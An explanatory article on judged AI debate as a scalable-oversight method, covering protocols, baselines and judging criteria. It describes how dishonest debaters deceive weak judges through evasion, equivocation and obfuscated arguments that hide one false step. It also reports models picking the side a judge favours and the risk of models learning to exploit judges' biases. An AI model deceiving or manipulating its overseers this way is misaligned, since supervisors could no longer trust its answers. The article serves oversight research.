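# Structured debate protocols: how people and models judge opposing arguments, in text and about images

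## What is a judged debate?

In a judged debate, two AI systems or two people argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do reads the arguments and decides which answer to accept. AI safety researchers study the method because it might let people or weaker models supervise systems whose work they cannot check by themselves.

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) reproduces a short example. Two vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, received a map of the United States shaded by each state's hospital beds per million people. Each answered a yes-or-no question comparing New Jersey with Georgia. One answered "no", meaning that New Jersey had more beds, and the other answered "yes", meaning that it did not. Answering a question about a picture in this way is called visual question answering.

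The two models then became debaters. Each wrote an argument for its own answer, read the other's argument, and wrote a reply. A round is one turn from each debater, so this debate had two rounds. The transcript is the written record of those rounds. In Adhikari and Lapata's protocol, the judge is a text-only model that reads the transcript and each debater's description of the image. It is called a blind judge because it never sees the image itself.

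This transcript would give a judge little to go on. The debaters agreed that a darker shade meant more beds, but each opened with a claim that supported the other side. The debater for "no" said that Georgia was the darker state, and its opponent said that New Jersey was darker and had more beds. Both reversed themselves in the second round. Anyone with the map could answer the question at a glance, but a blind judge can only spot the contradictions, which are on both sides. These were small models, of about seven billion parameters, so we can't infer from their confusion what a current system would write. The judge's position is still typical. Adhikari and Lapata staged debates only on questions where two models, asked separately, had given different answers (a disagreement set). At least one debater was therefore wrong in every debate, and the judge could not check the image itself.

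Researchers study judges in this position because of a problem called scalable oversight, which is how a supervisor can give accurate feedback to a system more capable than the supervisor. Much of today's training depends on such feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that score well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this procedure trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Bowman (2023), in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, gives the example of asking a model for molecules that might treat a new disease. If the model is right only some of the time and no person can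 check its answer, the answer is not much use.

### The 2018 argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed using debate for this purpose. They order tasks by difficulty. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can judge others without being able to perform them, such as a simulated robot's backflip. In harder tasks, even a finished, explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. One could train a second system to point out flaws, but its criticisms might be flawed too, and so might the replies to them. Continuing this sequence of criticisms and replies to its end produces a debate.

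In one form of judged debate, two agents see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge picks the winner, following an instruction such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss.

In one worked example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. A judge who stopped there would side with Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. All the possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, each chooses the most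 damaging reply available at every step, so the outcome of that path is evidence about which answer the whole tree supports.

The argument for honesty is that each debater wins by exposing errors in the other's case, so a false claim gives the opponent something to attack. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, a debater who lies will tend to lose. Training by self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself repeatedly, should then push it towards claims that survive attack. At equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing strategy, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can. After such training, the user can skip the debate and take the model's opening answer.

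To work out which questions a weak judge could answer with the help of debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm *H* whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question *q*. Alone, *H* computes *H*(*q*) and can answer questions in the complexity class P. If a model supplies a piece of evidence *x* for *H* to check, the pair can answer questions of the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts", which is the class NP. If an opponent then replies with *y*, the form becomes "there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts", meaning that some opening statement beats every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With polynomially many turns and perfect play, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory,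 however long it takes.

For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to some huge number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one of the halves is also false, and Bob says which. Alice must then split that half, Bob picks again, and after as many steps as the huge number has binary digits, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test whether that one number is prime. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a formal study of the game, likens this narrowing to factored cognition, in which a person breaks a hard task into pieces small enough to manage. Irving and colleagues present the complexity results, which concern perfect players and a judge who never errs, only as analogies.

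### What the argument assumes

The rules of a debate ensure only that the debaters compete. The most important claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", is an assumption, and Irving and colleagues acknowledge that whether it holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

In 2020, two years after the original proposal, Barnes and Christiano found a way for debate to fail. A debater on the wrong side can build an argument so long and intricate that the correct debater has no concise rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes this as the obfuscated-arguments problem. The argument contains a flaw, but no one can locate it, and a judge who sees a detailed case on one side and a general objection on the other may well choose wrongly.

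Refuting a lie also requires an opponent who can find it. Irving and colleagues assume debaters of roughly equal strength, which self-play provides because the same model argues both sides. Equal strength may not be enough if honesty takes more computation than deceit. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the 2018 framework required the honest debater to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest side succeeds with a polynomial number of steps, even when the dishonest side may use exponentially many. This solves the theoretical problem but doesn't establish whether a trained language model will find the honest strategy.

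The judge also has to recognise a good refutation. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge firmly believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues suggest remedies such as practice or a majority vote among several judges, but do not claim that these are enough. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) treats the danger as one that grows as debaters are trained, because a system rewarded for persuading a judge may learn to exploit the judge's biases. This is now called judge hacking. Bowman leaves open whether people have blind spots that training cannot remove.

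Some of the evidence must also be beyond dispute. Irving and colleagues observe that debating the result of a coin toss is pointless if nobody ever reveals the coin. The debate over the hospital map is close to this case, because neither model could show the judge a single patch of colour.

Finally, training has to reach the equilibrium and stay there. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that would prevent this. Both agents learn to be honest, then forget how to catch lies because they no longer meet any, and then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while.

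They also raise an objection to their own proposal, that training a powerful system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They answer that ordinary reinforcement learning can already teach a system to fool whatever scores it, and that debate at least rewards an opponent for exposing the trick. The strength of this answer depends on the quality of the opponent and the judge, so it relies on the same assumptions.

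### Debates that end in agreement

Much of the literature on "multi-agent debate" is about consensus debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and finish by agreeing or voting. Unlike a judged debate, it has no outside judge to decide the outcome. The aim is usually to get a better answer than one model would give alone, and researchers need not consider how a weaker party could supervise the models.

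The shared name causes confusion. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) surveyed 141 studies of debate among language models on text tasks and found no accepted definition. One early paper in their survey requires the models to reach a common answer, another does not require agreement, and a third has a judge manage the exchange and obtain the solution. Of the 151 designs they counted, 52.3% leave the final answer to the group and 39.1% to a judge. The designs with a judge are judged debates too, but their judges need not know less than the debaters, so their results may have little bearing on oversight.

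The two kinds of debate also require different amounts of trust. After Bowman's talk, a listener asked why models should not work as scientists do in peer review, where people argue for what they believe and a reviewer looks for weaknesses. Bowman replied that we can usually assume a person who wants to argue for a claim believes it, but we should not assume this of a language model. He thought the closer comparison was a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

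### What a debate has to beat

Experimenters test judged debate on questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer. It means little unless compared with the chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. A judge can also start below chance if a false belief favors the wrong answer. In Carro and colleagues' experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, human judges picked the correct statement from a pair only 41.3% of the time before reading a debate.

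Accuracy can overstate a judge's skill. If 70% of the answers under review are correct, a judge who approves every answer scores 70%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore uses macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two scores.

Every experiment needs to compare debate with direct answering, in which the judge answers without help from debaters, because some judges already know many of the answers. GPT-5.2, one of the model judges in Carro and colleagues' study, was right 84.85% of the time before reading any debate, when the experimenters had not prompted it to hold a particular belief. A score of 85% after the debates would have looked impressive, even though the debates had added almost nothing. Michael and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about obscure science-fiction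 stories that the judge had not read. In 91% of their debates, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%, so almost all accuracy above chance had to come from the debate.

The other comparison is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single model, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge may question it. The experimenters assign it the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person rates the output of one persuasive system with nobody to contradict it.

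Debate needs to be compared with both direct answering and consultancy. If debate beats direct answering, the debaters may only have given the judge missing facts, which one advocate might have done just as well. Only a comparison with consultancy can show whether the opponent added anything. But if debate beats consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports of several earlier experiments, it may look good only because the consultant misled the judge. A judge who trusts every consultant is right exactly half the time, whatever they knew beforehand. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. Elasky and colleagues use a fairer version, open consultancy, in which the consultant defends its own answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution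 for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adds double consultancy, where the judge sees independent answers from two consultants who never respond to each other. If debate does no better than double consultancy, its success comes from the second opinion and not from the rebuttals.

All these comparisons depend on what the judge lacks. An information gap is a difference in what the debaters and the judge can see, such as a story or image hidden from the judge. Irving and colleagues proposed using debaters who know more than the judge as a stand-in for debaters who think better, because in 2018 few systems outdid people at anything worth debating. In their own small experiment, the judge saw only a few pixels of a picture. Kenton and colleagues object that future systems will also differ from people in reasoning and skill. A debate that helps a judge who lacks a document, by quoting from it, may not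 help a judge who can see the whole problem but cannot follow the mathematics.

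## What rules does a debate protocol have to fix?

The 2018 proposal only outlines the game. Anyone running a debate also has to decide who defends which answer, whether the debaters write at the same time, how much they may write, what counts as evidence, and what the judge may do before the verdict. A badly chosen rule can give one side an advantage unrelated to being right.

In most tests of these rules, experimenters tell the models to win but don't train them to. This is only a proxy for what would happen if the models were rewarded for winning, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own experiments.

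### Who defends which answer

Experimenters usually assign the positions. This guarantees that the debaters disagree and lets each model argue both sides in turn, which matters because some answers are easier to defend than others. But one debater may then have to argue for an answer it would not give if asked directly. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) staged debates about short stories that only the debaters could read, and found that debaters with the wrong answer would often concede. Most of these debaters were commercial models whose developers had already trained them towards honesty. Concessions help the judge, but a model that meant to deceive would not concede, so results like these may make debate look better than it is. Khan and colleagues reduced the problem by pairing each correct answer with the most tempting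 wrong one and by rewording the prompts.

A protocol can also let a debater choose its side. In what Kenton and colleagues call open debate, one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer it prefers and its opponent defends the other. To test whether a sincerely mistaken model would mislead the judge, they reused the debates with assigned sides and treated as the protagonist whichever debater defended the answer the model gave when asked directly. That answer was correct on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. When it was wrong, judges were much more accurate than in open consultancy, where nobody contradicts the model, but when it was right, the opponent's arguments made judges somewhat less accurate. On questions about a hidden text, where the model was usually right, judges were more accurate overall with the unopposed consultant. That average doesn't show how well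 each protocol warns a supervisor when the model is wrong, which is what a supervisor most needs.

However, a debater's choice of side may not reveal what it believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They treated a stance as a belief if the model kept to it when they repeated and reworded the question, which left 145 usable questions out of 300. They then told each model that the judge's outlook conflicted with its stance, and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models tended to pick the side the judge would like. They were more persuasive when they defended their own stance, but the model that judged them had not been given the outlook described to the debaters. Yet when another model compared pairs of arguments by the same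 debater, it rated those against the debater's stance as better written, especially for clarity and relevance.

These questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show how any of this affects judges' accuracy. It does suggest that if a protocol is meant to have debaters argue for what they believe, the experimenter should record their answers before telling them anything about the judge.

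### Turns and rounds

Debaters can write simultaneously, seeing only the earlier rounds, or sequentially, with the second debater also reading what the first has just written. Sequential turns are closer to the 2018 theory, where debaters always reply to the previous statement. But they also give the second debater the last word and an extra chance to attack.

Carro and colleagues compared both formats in 2025 and found that sequential turns gave the second speaker a significant advantage. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between the two. These results are compatible because Carro and colleagues counted who won, whereas Kenton and colleagues counted correct verdicts and placed the correct answer first or second at random. A judge who favours the second speaker is more accurate when that speaker is right and less accurate when that speaker is wrong, so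 the effects can cancel out on average. The bias would still distort individual verdicts, and in training it would reward debaters for speaking second.

Simultaneous turns remove that advantage, but they also prevent each debater from answering the other's final statement. Either debater can therefore save a false claim for the last round.

Debates commonly run for three rounds. Khan and colleagues chose three so that a debater could criticise its opponent in the second round and defend itself in the third, but their evidence that the extra rounds help is weak. In debates of up to six rounds, a GPT-4-Turbo judge stayed about as accurate throughout, while the accuracy of the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped significantly after the second round. Model judges did best after one or two rounds. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one, leaving only opening statements, and saw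 no significant effect.

Khan and colleagues favor the explanation that the wrong side also becomes more persuasive as the debate goes on. Another possible explanation is that these models, from 2023 and 2024, had not been trained to debate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that trained debaters might make better use of later rounds. For now, little evidence supports the convention of using three rounds.

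### Length and quotations

Model judges tend to prefer longer arguments, even when they are worse. Khan and colleagues noticed this when they had debaters revise their arguments in response to criticism. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also longer, so the experimenters couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved. They then ran a tournament in which different debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words, and found that longer arguments earned higher ratings. In their main experiments they asked for arguments of about 100 words and discarded any under 70 or over 150, which kept a three-round transcript within 900 words.

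A length limit also helps people, who stop reading carefully if a transcript is too long, so Carro and colleagues allowed only 100 words a turn in their 2026 experiments with human judges. But a very tight limit leaves no room to define terms, which a dishonest debater can exploit, as happened in the trials described below.

If the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, either of them could invent a passage. Khan and colleagues therefore gave the debaters a tool that compares each quotation with the source and marks it as verified if the words match exactly. They told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

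Khan and colleagues tested the rule by running debates with arguments alone, with quotations alone, and with both. The GPT-4-Turbo judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone, so on balance the debaters' own prose helped the wrong side. They kept the prose anyway because a debate made up only of quotations is unnatural for people to read.

Checking that a quotation is accurate doesn't show what it means in context. A debater can quote a real sentence and leave out the next one, and the judge depends on the opponent to supply it. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the most common cause was a weak case from the correct debater, who had usually picked poor quotations. Model judges also sometimes believed unverified quotations despite the instruction.

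The rule suits questions whose answers lie in a document. Khan and colleagues expect debates in other fields to need different evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. Without such evidence, they warn, a debater with the wrong answer could make up another story in which its answer is correct.

### What the judge may do

A debate protocol has to specify whether the judge can ask questions, which could steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Khan and colleagues tested this by letting the judge comment after each round, and both debaters could read the comments. Human judges were exactly as accurate as those who only read a finished transcript, and model judges were less accurate. Kenton and colleagues left questions out of their debates because of this result. The result comes from reading-comprehension questions, where the judge mostly lacks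 facts that a good debater would quote unprompted. It may not hold where the judge has the facts but cannot follow the reasoning.

The order in which the judge reads the two cases also matters, because some model judges prefer whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Khan and colleagues found that this positional bias was strongest in GPT-3.5-Turbo and much weaker in people. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when they swapped the two sides, with more than 98% confidence both times. The researchers therefore had model judges read every debate twice, once in each order.

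This doubles the amount of judging, and Kenton and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to average accuracy. Their judges were often biased too, but putting the correct answer first in a random half of the debates was enough to stop the bias from distorting the average. They also report that Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first when they used a single order, which would overstate the accuracy of a judge that tends to choose the first answer.

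Randomizing the order of the arguments is enough for an experimenter who wants an average. But in training, each verdict becomes a reward, and a verdict that depends on the order rewards the wrong behaviour in that debate, even if the errors cancel out over thousands of debates. Judging each debate twice, once in each order, at least shows which verdicts are unreliable. Carro and colleagues explained in 2025 that this works only with simultaneous turns, because in a sequential debate the second speaker replies to the first, and the reply makes no sense if the judge reads it first.

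### How dishonest debaters evaded free text

All the rules so far assume that a debater caught in an error will lose. In late 2019, a team at OpenAI tested this assumption with people in every role. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates over puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other dishonestly for a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

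At first the debaters wrote freely, in statements of up to 350 characters. The dishonest debater could usually avoid committing to a clear position. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and then posed a new question, which delayed an answer and changed the subject. Other dishonest debaters broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true. If the honest debater spent the debate attacking that framework, the judge never heard a positive case for the right answer. Even capable, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable.

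The team responded by making debaters commit to explicit claims and narrowing the debate to one of them. Under the new rules, each side supported its answer with two to four claims, using no more than 250 characters in total, and then listed objections to the other side's claims. A debater could concede an objection or contest it. One contested objection became the whole subject of the next round, where both sides again made claims and objections. This narrowing, called recursion, stopped when nobody contested anything further or when the debate reached a fixed depth. The judge then ruled on the last dispute, and whoever won it won the entire debate. A debater could no longer hide a false claim among several true ones, because the opponent could make the outcome depend on the false one.

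The short statements then caused a new problem. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". Displacement is the amount of water an object pushes aside. If "the iceberg" means only the remaining ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater switched between the two meanings to suit each objection, and the honest debater had too few characters to explain the trick to the judge.

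Barnes and colleagues dealt with this through cross-examination, which let a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debater will attack later, so it can't tailor its answer. If it answers that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling, and if it answers that the air is included, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In the complexity analogy, this rule extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. A language model is easy to copy, but with people the team had to approximate copying, for instance by going back to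 an earlier round whenever an answer surprised the other side.

Each new rule tended to create a need for another. *Debate update*, published by Barnes and Christiano in December 2020, lists several. Debaters could mislead with a set of claims that were all true, so the team let them contest whether the claims supported the answer. A dishonest debater could return to the same question endlessly, so the team began deducting a little from a debater's score for choosing where to go next.

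The protocol also needed a rule for probabilities. Suppose the honest estimate for a claim is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The claim turns out to be true 98 times in 100, and in each of those 98 cases the exaggerated figure looks better. A judge who picks the better answer each time would therefore reward overconfidence. The team scored probabilities by a rule that heavily penalizes near-certainty when the claim proves false, and had debaters aim for a high average score instead of a high number of wins.

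### The obfuscated-arguments problem

None of these rules helps if the honest debater doesn't know where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody can find its factors in practice, though quick tests can prove that it has some. A dishonest debater can claim it has none, pick a suitable value, and argue that there are no factors below that value and none above it. At least one of these last two claims is false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular argument would fool a judge, because it looks so unlike an honest proof.

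They also give a general recipe. Let *F* be the false answer. The dishonest debater picks a claim *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and argues for both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Since *F* is false, exactly one of these is false (the second if *A* is true, the first if *A* is false), but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater then supports each claim with another pair, built in the same way around a new uncertain claim. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 steps, and exactly one is false. Someone who checks a step at random will almost always find it sound.

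The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because a true conclusion may also need many steps, each of which must be right. A dishonest opponent can always claim that there must be a mistake somewhere, and to the judge this looks much like an honest debater's suspicion of a flawed argument. The honest debater may have an excellent reason for that suspicion, such as long experience with similar problems, but be unable to explain it to a layperson in a few steps.

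Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they had been studying. Their evidence comes from informal work by a small group. They don't report how often judges were fooled, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Still, if debaters can't always find the flaw, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few of them. That is more limited than the 2018 argument suggested, which was that a judge could use a short exchange to check an enormous tree of reasoning.

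*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around the problem that doesn't require the opponent to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks its answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only states how probable each subclaim is. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The next round is about that subclaim, and a human judges the last one. The prover gains by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. If one subclaim in ten is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each a one-in-ten chance of being false, and the prover can't gain by disputing any of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this with not much more computation than the prover uses. For a correct argument to win, the prover must know the answers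 to its own subclaims, and the argument must be stable. Roughly, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be no more than ρε, where ρ is a fixed number that is smaller for more stable arguments. A conclusion drawn from two-thirds of a large set of drug trials meets this condition, because a few bad trials would not overturn it. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but doesn't let false answers through. The July 2026 version corrects the definition of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The theorems are about the best available strategies and don't show whether training would lead language models to them.

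### A simple protocol in full

Most experiments with language models use no recursive procedures. Carro and colleagues' 2026 protocol is typical. Both debaters are copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the judge is either a person without expertise in the subject or a weaker model. No document is hidden from the judge, so the debaters have no quotation tool. Khan and colleagues' protocol does hide a document from the judge, and it gives the debaters a tool for quoting from it at every turn.

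1. **Positions.** The experimenters write two statements, one true and one false. In one case, the true statement is that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the false one is that it concentrated on exploratory research. They assign one statement to each debater.
2. **Instructions.** Each debater learns the rules: three turns, within 100 words a turn. It must also keep to a broader position that fits its statement, in this case that supersonic airliners did or did not exist. Without this requirement, the two models might drift into saying the same thing in different words. The debaters don't learn what the judge believes.
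3. **First verdict.** Before reading anything, the judge picks the statement that seems correct and gives a confidence from 0 to 100.
4. **Round one.** Both debaters write an opening argument at the same time, without seeing each other's.
5. **Round two.** Each debater receives both openings. Both write again at the same time, and can now attack what the other said.
6. **Round three.** Each debater receives the transcript of the first two rounds and writes its last argument. Neither can reply to the other's.
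7. **Order.** The experimenters prepare a second version with the debaters' arguments swapped in every round, so 100 pairs of statements produce 200 debates.
8. **Final verdict.** The judge reads the transcript, without asking questions, then picks a statement again and gives a new confidence. Each human judge sees only one debate, so nothing carries over from another. The experimenters compare the final verdict with the first one to see whether the debate moved the judge towards the truth or away from it.

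## How does a judge weigh opposing arguments?

At the end of the protocol above, the judge picks a statement and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. The protocol doesn't specify how to reach that verdict from the arguments. Researchers have tried instructions ranging from a bare request for a winner to a formula that calculates the result. A stricter procedure makes a verdict easier to inspect, but it doesn't supply facts that the debate left out.

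### A verdict and a confidence score

With the loosest instruction, the judge names the answer that seems right and says how sure it is. The confidence score records shifts that don't change the verdict. For example, if a debate lowers a judge's confidence in a false statement from 90 to 55, the judge still calls the statement true but has moved towards the right answer.

A judge's confidence score is informative only if it matches the judge's accuracy, so about 80% of verdicts given with 80% confidence should be correct. Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo judge sometimes fell far short of this, giving opposite verdicts on the same debate with near certainty each time.

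A judge can use the transcript alone to check whether a debater has contradicted itself, whether it has answered an objection, and which points both sides accept. A quotation tool also lets the judge check the wording of quotations. For everything else, the judge relies on what it already knows or trusts what the debaters say. An experimenter who sees only the verdict can't tell whether the judge followed the better argument, the better prose or its own prior belief.

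### Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises

Argumentation theory, the study of how people reason and persuade in ordinary language, offers more specific criteria. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveys the field and distinguishes three aspects of quality. Logical quality is how well the premises support the conclusion, rhetorical quality is how well the argument persuades its audience, and dialectical quality is how much it helps resolve a disagreement. A supervisor wants the judge to reward logical quality, but a debater trained to win benefits from anything that persuades the judge.

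An argument has good logical quality, or is cogent, if its premises are acceptable, relevant and together sufficient. Wachsmuth and colleagues discuss a short argument against the death penalty. Its premises are that everyone, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life and that executing a person violates that right. Its unstated conclusion is that the death penalty is wrong.

A premise is acceptable if the audience has good reason to believe it. Some people would reject the first premise here because they think a murderer gives up the right to life. Theorists speak of acceptability rather than truth because the truth is often unclear. In a debate, belief bias can therefore make a false premise acceptable to the judge.

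A premise is relevant if it supports the conclusion. Suppose the speaker added that executions cost more than life imprisonment. That might be a good reason to abolish them, but it would not help show that they violate anyone's rights.

Premises are sufficient if together they give enough reason to accept the conclusion. Someone could agree that execution violates a right and still think that a state may sometimes override that right, as many people believe it may in war. The speaker would need another premise to persuade this person. An irrelevant premise, even a true one, does not help make the premises sufficient.

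Each side in a debate must also deal with objections. Wachsmuth and colleagues call an argument globally sufficient if it counters all of them, but note that the number of possible objections may be infinite. One solution is to require speakers to answer only the objections they could anticipate. In a judged debate the opponent raises the objections, so the judge can check whether each was answered, but may miss a decisive objection that the opponent failed to raise.

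Some of these criteria are harder to apply to a transcript than others. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) tested how well software could learn to rate 15 dimensions of quality from an argument's text alone, and had moderate success with most of them. But they point out that relevance can depend on context, and acceptability on knowledge of the topic. A judge who knows less than the debaters will therefore have trouble assessing acceptability. Sufficiency can be just as hard to assess, because the judge would have to know what the debaters left out.

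### Dividing points between the sides

*Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025) turns criteria like these into a scoring system for deciding whether a news item is real or fake. Four debaters argue that the item is real and four that it is fake. They make opening statements, rebut each other, debate freely and give closing statements. One judge then writes a neutral summary, and five others each score one dimension: factuality, source reliability, reasoning quality, clarity or ethics. All the debaters and judges are instances of GPT-4o, whereas a test of oversight would use judges weaker than the debaters.

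Each of the five judges divides seven points between the two sides, in whole numbers. The total is 35, an odd number, so the sides can't tie and the system always returns a verdict of real or fake.

One item claimed that drinking high-proof liquor can prevent COVID-19 infection. The side defending the claim received two points for factuality, one for source reliability, two for reasoning, three for clarity and two for ethics. It lost 10 to 25, and the system correctly classified the claim as fake.

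Weighting the five dimensions equally could produce strange results. Suppose the side defending a claim lost two points to five on factuality but won four to three on each of the other four dimensions. It would have 18 of the 35 points, and the system would call the claim real.

Han and colleagues found that the full system was more accurate than both direct answering and a standard debate with two debaters and one judge. They tested it on Weibo21 (a collection of Chinese social-media posts), FakeNewsDataset, and 596 Chinese news items that appeared in early 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended.

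| Accuracy (%) | Weibo21 | FakeNewsDataset | News from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 67.1 | 66.3 | 74.5 |
| Standard debate | 77.0 | 74.8 | 78.7 |
| Debate-to-Detect, factuality score only | 78.9 | 76.7 | – |
| Debate-to-Detect, all five scores | 82.2 | 81.7 | 83.9 |

Accuracy was three to five percentage points higher when judges scored all five dimensions than when they scored factuality alone. But the full version also uses more judges, so some or all of the gain may come from the larger panel rather than the extra criteria. Han and colleagues removed the longest items from the first two collections, along with vague or unverifiable posts from Weibo21. On the original, unfiltered collections, accuracy was 78.8% and 81.2%, still well above direct answering.

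The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of debater. Han and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with another model, one stage at a time, and measured the F1 score, which balances missed fakes against false alarms. Using the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge lowered the score by 6.9 points, and using the stronger GPT-4.1 raised it by 3.0 points. Neither model changed the score as much at any other stage.

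Han and colleagues then tested for order effects by reversing which side spoke first. The verdict changed for 7 of 100 fake items and 5 of 100 real ones. Renaming the sides from "Affirmative" and "Negative" to "Supporter" and "Skeptic" changed the verdict for 5 fake items and 4 real ones. They conclude that the system is robust. Some of these changes may be random, because the debaters' wording varies from run to run, but neither the speaking order nor the side names have any bearing on whether the news is true.

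The most serious limitation is that the judges can't look anything up. They score a summary of the debate, so they also depend on that summary being fair. In the debate about liquor, one side cited a doctor, and the other replied that the original interview showed the doctor had been misquoted. The judge of source reliability gave the second side six points out of seven without seeing the interview. The debaters had no access to outside sources either, so the judge couldn't rule out that one of them had invented the evidence.

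### Questions that fit the argument

A judge can test an argument by asking questions suited to its type. The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued common patterns of reasoning, called argumentation schemes, and listed critical questions for each. For an argument from expert opinion, for example, the judge can ask whether the person cited is an expert in the relevant field, whether they really said what the speaker claims, and whether other experts agree. With such a list, the judge doesn't have to rely on the opponent to raise the obvious challenges.

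*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, September 2026) presents a four-phase protocol built around this idea. A judge questions a single model about its own answer to a moral dilemma. This isn't a two-sided debate, but a judge could put the same kind of questions to each side of one.

In the first phase, the model gives a verdict on the dilemma, and the experimenters record the reasoning before the verdict and the justification that accompanies it. In the second, a judge model identifies the main argumentation scheme and rewrites its critical questions to fit the people and stakes in the dilemma. The model answers these questions in the third phase. In the fourth, two judge models score the answers for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, on a scale from 1 (not met) to 3 (fully met). They also score the defence as a whole and separately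 record whether the model kept a stable position.

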